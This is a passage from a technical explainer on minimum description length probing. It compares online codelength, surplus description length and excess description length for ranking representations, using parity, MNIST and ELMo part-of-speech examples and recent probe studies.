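The exact Bayesian codelength is the negative base-2 logarithm of the evidence, so the probe with the highest evidence also has the shortest Bayesian code. Immer and colleagues acknowledge this equivalence but report average log evidence per example.

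They say their aim differs from that of Voita and Titov, whose method they describe as a way of comparing probes and not representations. That description is too narrow, because the method has mainly been used to compare layers. The actual difference is that the MDL experiments use the same probe for every layer, which a researcher can easily change. Sun and colleagues state the general MDL rule, which is to choose the class of models with the shortest achievable code for the data.

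To choose among the ten settings, Alice uses the shortest code for each layer and adds 3.3 bits to name the probe. She could also avoid choosing by averaging the probabilities that the ten codes give to the whole sequence of labels. The resulting code is at most 3.3 bits longer than the best of the ten.

The shortest online codes at layers 0, 1 and 2 are 163, 87 and 107 kbits for real tags, and 275, 477 and 696 kbits for control tags. All six come from probes with a single hidden layer. The three for control tags also come from the widest probe in the table, so a wider one might shorten them.

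Identifying the chosen option takes few bits only when there are few options. In one analysis, Immer and colleagues gave every weight of a linear probe its own weight decay and adjusted it to raise the evidence. The weight decays formed two clusters, one so high that it effectively removed its weights. Bob would need these values because they determine the prior. For the 46,000 weights of a linear probe on ELMo, just marking which ones to remove could take up to 46,000 bits, about half the online codelength for real tags at layer 1. The per-layer weight decay in their main results involves only a handful of numbers, so the bits needed to send them are negligible.

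### Linear and nonlinear probes on current language models

Recent comparisons mostly find that an MLP adds little to a linear probe, and that some of what it adds comes from memorisation. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense. They compared a linear probe with an MLP of 64 hidden units and gave both a control task. The MLP was usually slightly more accurate at identifying base forms, but on average it was less selective than the linear probe on both properties, so even 64 hidden units left room for memorising.

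*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used an MLP and a control task on 12 tasks and six models. The MLP decoded the task where simpler decoders failed in only 5 of the 72 task-model combinations. The control task also prevented a false positive. For the colour of an object, the correct answer was among the MLP's top ten guesses in 82% to 88% of cases, but the control scores were 88% to 99%, and on every model they were at least as high as the score on the real task.

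A nonlinear probe can also do much worse than a linear one. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The MLP beat the linear probe in ten of 18 comparisons on Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, but never by more than 0.03. On Mistral with mixed-language text, it scored 0.699 and the linear probe scored 0.893. An MLP can usually imitate a linear probe closely, so the drop more likely comes from poor training or overfitting than from a limit on what the MLP can represent.

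The pattern also holds when probes predict a number instead of a class. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimated values for reinforcement learning from the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, using a linear probe and seven MLPs. The best MLP lowered the average error from 0.124 to 0.117, but no MLP matched the linear probe's correlation of 0.834 with the true values.

None of these scores is a codelength. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) comes closer to a comparison in bits. It uses linear probes for its main results on whether a model has inferred its opponent's type, then checks them with an MLP with two hidden layers and, separately, with MDL probing. The result on Mistral is a good reason for a study that computes codelengths to include a linear probe among the candidates. Adding one to the ten settings would raise the number of bits needed to identify the best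 one from 3.3 to 3.5.

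## How does the answer depend on the size of the dataset?

A codelength usually keeps growing as the dataset grows, and a larger dataset can also change which representation has the shortest code. With 461 part-of-speech labels, ELMo's embedding layer had the shortest codelength of the three layers, but with 474,838 labels it had the longest. Whitney et al. raised this dependence on dataset size as an objection in a 2021 workshop paper, and Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) explain it in a blog post. They propose measuring what it takes to reach a given loss instead, but the user has to choose that loss and have enough labels to reach it.

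### Why codelength keeps growing

If the representation doesn't fully determine the labels, encoding each label takes some bits even with a perfect probe. In the earlier example with four classes, the codelength for representation A is 960 bits for 1,600 labels, and the probe's loss then stays at about 0.30 bits per label. With 16,000 labels, the codelength would be 960 + 14,400 × 0.30 = 5,280 bits, although the probe would have learned almost nothing from the additional data. The compression factor would rise from 3.33 to 6.06, and would approach 2/0.30 = 6.67 as more labels were added.

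A rough formula shows when two representations change places. Suppose that a probe takes *c* bits to learn and then *a* bits per label, so its codelength for *n* labels is about *c* + *an*. Two representations then have equal codelengths at

*n* = (*c*₁ − *c*₂) / (*a*₂ − *a*₁).

The order of the two codelengths reverses as the dataset grows only if the representation that takes more bits to learn has the lower loss afterwards. If both settle at the same loss, the difference in bits stays constant while both codelengths grow, so their ratio approaches 1.

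### A noisy copy of the label against the raw data

Whitney et al. illustrate the reversal with a parity task. Each input is a string of random bits. The label is 1 if the bits in a fixed but unknown subset of positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the raw input. For example, the inputs might have 100 bits, and the copy might be wrong 10% of the time.

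With the noisy copy, the best prediction gives the copied label a probability of 0.9. Coding the labels with this prediction takes 0.469 bits per label on average, and more data can't reduce that.

With the raw input, each label provides one equation about the unknown subset. If a new input is a sum (modulo 2) of earlier inputs, Bob can work out its label from theirs, and Alice sends nothing. Otherwise the two labels are equally likely and she sends 1 bit. Since at most 100 inputs can be independent of the ones before them, the codelength never exceeds 100 bits. It takes 101.6 examples on average to collect 100 independent inputs, and after that Alice sends no more bits.

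| Labels (uniform code, bits) | Noisy copy: bits | Noisy copy: compression factor | Raw input: bits | Raw input: compression factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 2.13 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 47 | 2.13 | 99 | 1.01 |
| 213 | 100 | 2.13 | 100 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 469 | 2.13 | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 4,690 | 2.13 | 100 | 100 |

The codelengths are equal at *n* = 100/0.469, or about 213. If Alice and Bob also had to learn how often the copy is wrong, the copy's codelength would increase by 3 or 4 bits, and the codelengths would be equal at *n* ≈ 206.

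A ranking by the loss of the latest probe reverses much earlier than a ranking by codelength. After 100 examples, the raw input already has the lower expected loss on the next label (0.39 bits), but its code is still 52 bits longer. It takes another 113 labels to make up the difference.

As the dataset grows, the compression ratio stays at 0.469 for the noisy copy but falls from 1 towards 0 for the raw input. The raw input's 100-fold compression at 10,000 labels therefore reflects the size of the dataset as much as the quality of the representation.

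These figures assume that Alice and Bob solve the equations exactly, by Gaussian elimination. Neural networks trained by gradient descent generally have great difficulty learning parities of many bits, so with an ordinary MLP probe, the noisy copy could continue to give the shorter code for far more than 213 labels.

### Reversals on real data

Whitney et al. tested whether rankings also change on real tasks. On MNIST, they compared the raw pixels with two learned representations: the last hidden layer of a small network trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and the eight numbers to which a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on MNIST reduced each image. They also compared ELMo's three layers on part-of-speech tagging. Their figures, converted here from nats to bits, are:

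| Representation | Codelength, small dataset | Codelength, large dataset | Loss per label after the large dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | **60 labels** | **31,936 labels** | |
| CIFAR-10 network | 177 | 3,124 | 0.07 |
| Raw pixels | 213 | 7,216 | 0.14 |
| VAE | 135 | 7,067 | 0.19 |
| **Part of speech** | **461 labels** | **474,838 labels** | |
| ELMo layer 0 | 1,276 | 133,310 | 0.25 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 1,456 | 75,956 | 0.12 |
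| ELMo layer 2 | 1,468 | 94,451 | 0.13 |

On MNIST, the VAE's representation gives the shortest code for 60 labels, but for 31,936 labels, the code from the CIFAR-10 network's representation is less than half as long as the VAE's. The VAE represents each image with only eight numbers, which are easy for a probe to learn from but limit how low its loss can go.

The ranking would probably have reversed again with a little more data. At 31,936 labels, the VAE's code is still 149 bits shorter than the raw pixels' code, but its loss is now about 0.04 bits per label higher. If both losses stayed constant, the pixels would have the shorter code after another 2,600 to 5,200 labels, depending on how the published losses were rounded.

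After 461 labels, the codelength for ELMo's layer 0 was 180 bits shorter than for layer 1. The two layers' losses were almost equal at that point, but layer 1's eventually fell 0.13 bits per label below layer 0's. A gap of that size would cancel the 180 bits in about 1,400 labels, so the order probably reversed within the first few thousand labels, less than 1% of the Penn Treebank. Layer 0 may do well at first because a common word such as "the" always has the same vector there, which makes its usual tag easy to learn.

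The ranking at 461 labels is also weak evidence. Each dataset in this experiment is about 3.6 times the size of the previous one, so only about three trained probes contribute to each codelength at 461 labels. Whitney et al.'s tables give no standard errors. The order at 474,838 labels matches the one Voita and Titov found with all 950,028. The reversal therefore doesn't contradict their ranking of the layers, but a study with a few hundred labels might have reached a different ranking.

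### Fixing the loss instead of the number of labels

Surplus description length (SDL) counts only the loss above a target ε, which has nothing to do with the rounding step written ε earlier. If L(*i*) is the expected loss of a probe trained on *i* labels, then

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(*i*) − ε),

where the sum runs over all *i*, without an upper limit. On the learning curve, this is the area above a horizontal line at height ε. Once the loss has fallen below the line, and provided that it stays there, more data adds nothing.

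The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of labels needed to bring the expected loss to ε or below. Unlike a codelength, it can also be defined using another measure of success, such as 95% accuracy.

Here are both measures for the parity task. Whitney et al. start their sum at *i* = 1, but these figures include the first label, which Alice sends before any training:

| Target (bits per label) | Noisy copy: SDL | Noisy copy: labels needed | Raw input: SDL | Raw input: labels needed |
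|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 100 |
| 0.1 | infinite | never reached | 90 | 103 |

Neither measure changes as the dataset grows, but the ranking now depends on the target. The noisy copy is better for targets above 0.469 bits and the raw input for targets below that.

On the real tasks, Whitney et al. set the target ε to 0.1 nats (0.144 bits). With 60 MNIST labels or 461 part-of-speech labels, no representation reached the target, so their method gave only lower bounds. Giving only lower bounds in such cases is an advantage over codelength, which ranks representations however few labels there are.

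On the larger MNIST dataset, the CIFAR-10 network reached the target with 3,395 labels and an SDL of 376 bits, while the raw pixels needed 31,936 labels and 2,650 bits. The VAE never reached it. Each label count is the first tested size at which the loss was low enough. For the CIFAR-10 network, the previous size tested was about 2,170, so the true requirement is between about 2,170 and 3,395 labels.

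ELMo's layer 1 reached the target with 237,967 labels and an SDL of 3,989 bits, and layer 2 reached it with 474,838 labels and an SDL of 10,199 bits. Layer 0 did not reach it. The ELMo SDL figures need some caution because they don't quite fit the codelengths in the same table. Layer 0's loss stayed above the target, so its SDL so far should equal its codelength minus 0.144 bits per label, or about 64,800 bits, but the published lower bound is 59,000.

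### What a target costs

Whitney et al. suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as ε. Their blog post adds a small allowance for estimation error. For a practical system, they would take ε from the design requirements. An investigator who wants to know which layer encodes parts of speech has no such requirements, so the choice of ε is more arbitrary. All three ELMo layers would have met a target of 0.2 nats, and none would have met a target of 0.05 nats.

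The target also has to be the same for every representation. If each representation's target were the lowest loss it allows, the noisy copy would have a surplus of zero and appear perfect.

Whitney et al. first define SDL with ε set to H(Y|X), the unavoidable uncertainty in the labels. This SDL is bounded for the parity task but not in general, although they describe it as bounded. Learning a model with *d* parameters typically takes about (*d*/2) log₂ *n* bits, which grows without limit as *n* increases. The target must therefore be slightly above the unavoidable loss to keep the sum finite, even if the researcher knows that loss exactly.

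Reaching a target close to the unavoidable loss can take a very large number of labels. If the excess loss falls in proportion to *t*^(−*b*), halving the distance between the target and the unavoidable loss multiplies the number of labels needed by 2^(1/*b*). This factor is between 4.7 and 8.7 for *b* between 0.32 and 0.45, the range estimated above for ELMo's layer 1.

Guaranteeing the accuracy of an SDL estimate takes even more data. Whitney et al. prove a bound for losses between 0 and 1. Suppose the target takes fewer than 1,000 labels to reach, and a researcher wants the estimate to be within 50 units of the true SDL with 95% probability. Under this worst-case bound, the researcher needs about 2,120 independent datasets of 1,001 examples each, or 2.1 million labels. Computation is less of an obstacle, as the ELMo evaluation took about an hour on one graphics processor.

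### Excess description length

Excess description length (EDL), which Donoway and colleagues introduced in January 2026, avoids choosing a target. As explained earlier, it is the online codelength minus *n* times the final model's test loss. A researcher can compute it for a dataset of any size, but it still depends on that size. Suppose a text contains 1,000 equally common word types, each with a random control tag drawn uniformly from 45, and a probe that learns a word's tag perfectly from one occurrence. Donoway and colleagues analyse this situation as a coupon collector's problem, in which a learner has to encounter every item in a collection. Their formulas give:

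| Labels | Online codelength (bits) | Test loss (bits per label) | EDL (bits) | EDL per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 523 | 4.97 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 3,472 | 2.02 | 1,451 | 1.45 |
| 1,790 | 4,575 | 0.92 | 2,934 | 1.64 |
| 10,000 | 5,492 | 0.0002 | 5,489 | 0.55 |

After training on 100 labels, the probe has seen few of the words that appear in new text, so its test loss is high and the EDL is small. The EDL grows fastest at 1,000 labels, an average of one per word type, and eventually levels off at about 5,490 bits, the number needed to write down the whole list of tags. In their main text, Donoway and colleagues place the acceleration near 1,000 × ln 1,000, or about 6,900 labels, but by their formula the EDL has almost stopped growing by then.

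They prove that EDL is at least zero on average if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. Overfitting breaks this condition. In the earlier example of 1,600 random labels, the EDL was about zero. If overconfidence raises the probe's test loss from 2 to 3 bits per label, the EDL becomes 3,200 − 4,800 = −1,600 bits.

Donoway and colleagues also show that EDL converges to SDL, which they define relative to the lowest loss the model class can achieve, but only per label. If the final test loss is 1/√*n* bits above that minimum, the difference per label vanishes as *n* grows, but the total difference is √*n* bits, or 100 bits for 10,000 labels. The result is also weak because both measures divided by *n* go to zero anyway for a model that approaches the lowest loss.

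EDL measures how much a model has learned, so a smaller value doesn't mean a better representation. On the parity task, the noisy copy's EDL is zero at every dataset size if the error rate is known, because there is nothing to learn. For the raw input, EDL is about 0 bits at 50 labels, 60 at 100 and almost 100 at 110. A researcher who preferred the smaller EDL would choose the noisy copy even at 10,000 labels, where its code is 47 times as long. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a similar quantity, the area under the loss curve above the final loss, as a simple estimate of how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data.

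Donoway and colleagues use the dependence on *n* in fine-tuning to distinguish eliciting a capability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. They report that, as the dataset grows, EDL per label token falls steadily when the capability is elicited but initially rises when it is taught, as in the table above. The pattern held for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. When they taught a model a component skill beforehand, the information it needed for the main task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Shuffling the labels brought the EDL close to zero.

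*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that a few bits from a single example can be enough to unlock much of a model's maximum performance on a capability it already has. Its experiments support EDL as a measure of what fine-tuning adds, but they don't test it as a way of ranking frozen representations.

### Checking the order at several sizes

Researchers can still use codelength if they ask which representation is better for a given number of labels. If one representation is better with 500 labels and another with 500,000, a ranking that changes with *n* is correct. Whitney et al. themselves accept that a measure tied to one dataset size may be the right choice if no more data will be available. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, count sensitivity to early learning as a strength of the online code, because a representation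 gets a short codelength only if it supports good predictions from part of the data as well as from all of it.

The online code already provides the information needed to check a ranking. Adding up the blocks one at a time gives the codelength at every size in the schedule. Here are the running totals for A and for representation C from the section on block schedules:

| Labels sent | A: total bits | C: total bits | Shorter code |
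|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 | equal |
| 200 | 320 | 310 | C |
| 400 | 480 | 510 | A |
| 800 | 680 | 750 | A |
| 1,600 | 960 | 910 | C |

The order changes twice, but the final totals of 960 and 910 don't show this. The loss on the last block is 0.35 bits per label for A and 0.20 for C, which suggests that C's lead will keep growing. If the representation with the shorter code had the higher loss on the last block, its lead would be shrinking, and dividing the lead by the difference in loss would give a rough estimate of how many more labels it would take for the order to reverse.

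This check works best on a single long run over randomly ordered data, repeated with several different orders. Voita and Titov's schedule sets block sizes as percentages of the dataset, so recomputing the codelength on a smaller sample changes the block sizes as well as the number of labels.

The best probe can also change with the number of labels, which may cause a reversal if a study uses only one probe. Li and colleagues therefore train several probes and predict each label with a weighted average of their predictions. A probe gains weight when it predicts well. At each step, a small and shrinking share of the total weight is spread evenly over all the probes, so one that starts badly can still get most of the weight later. Bob can compute the same weights, so Alice doesn't have to tell him which probe to use.

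Li and colleagues cite a bound under which switching twice among four probes over 50,000 labels adds at most about 35 bits to the codelength achieved by knowing the best sequence of probes in advance. In their experiments on image models, mixtures that assumed one probe was best for the whole dataset gave significantly longer codes. Switching removes only the reversals caused by a poorly chosen probe. On the parity task, the noisy copy would still have the shorter code with fewer than 213 labels.
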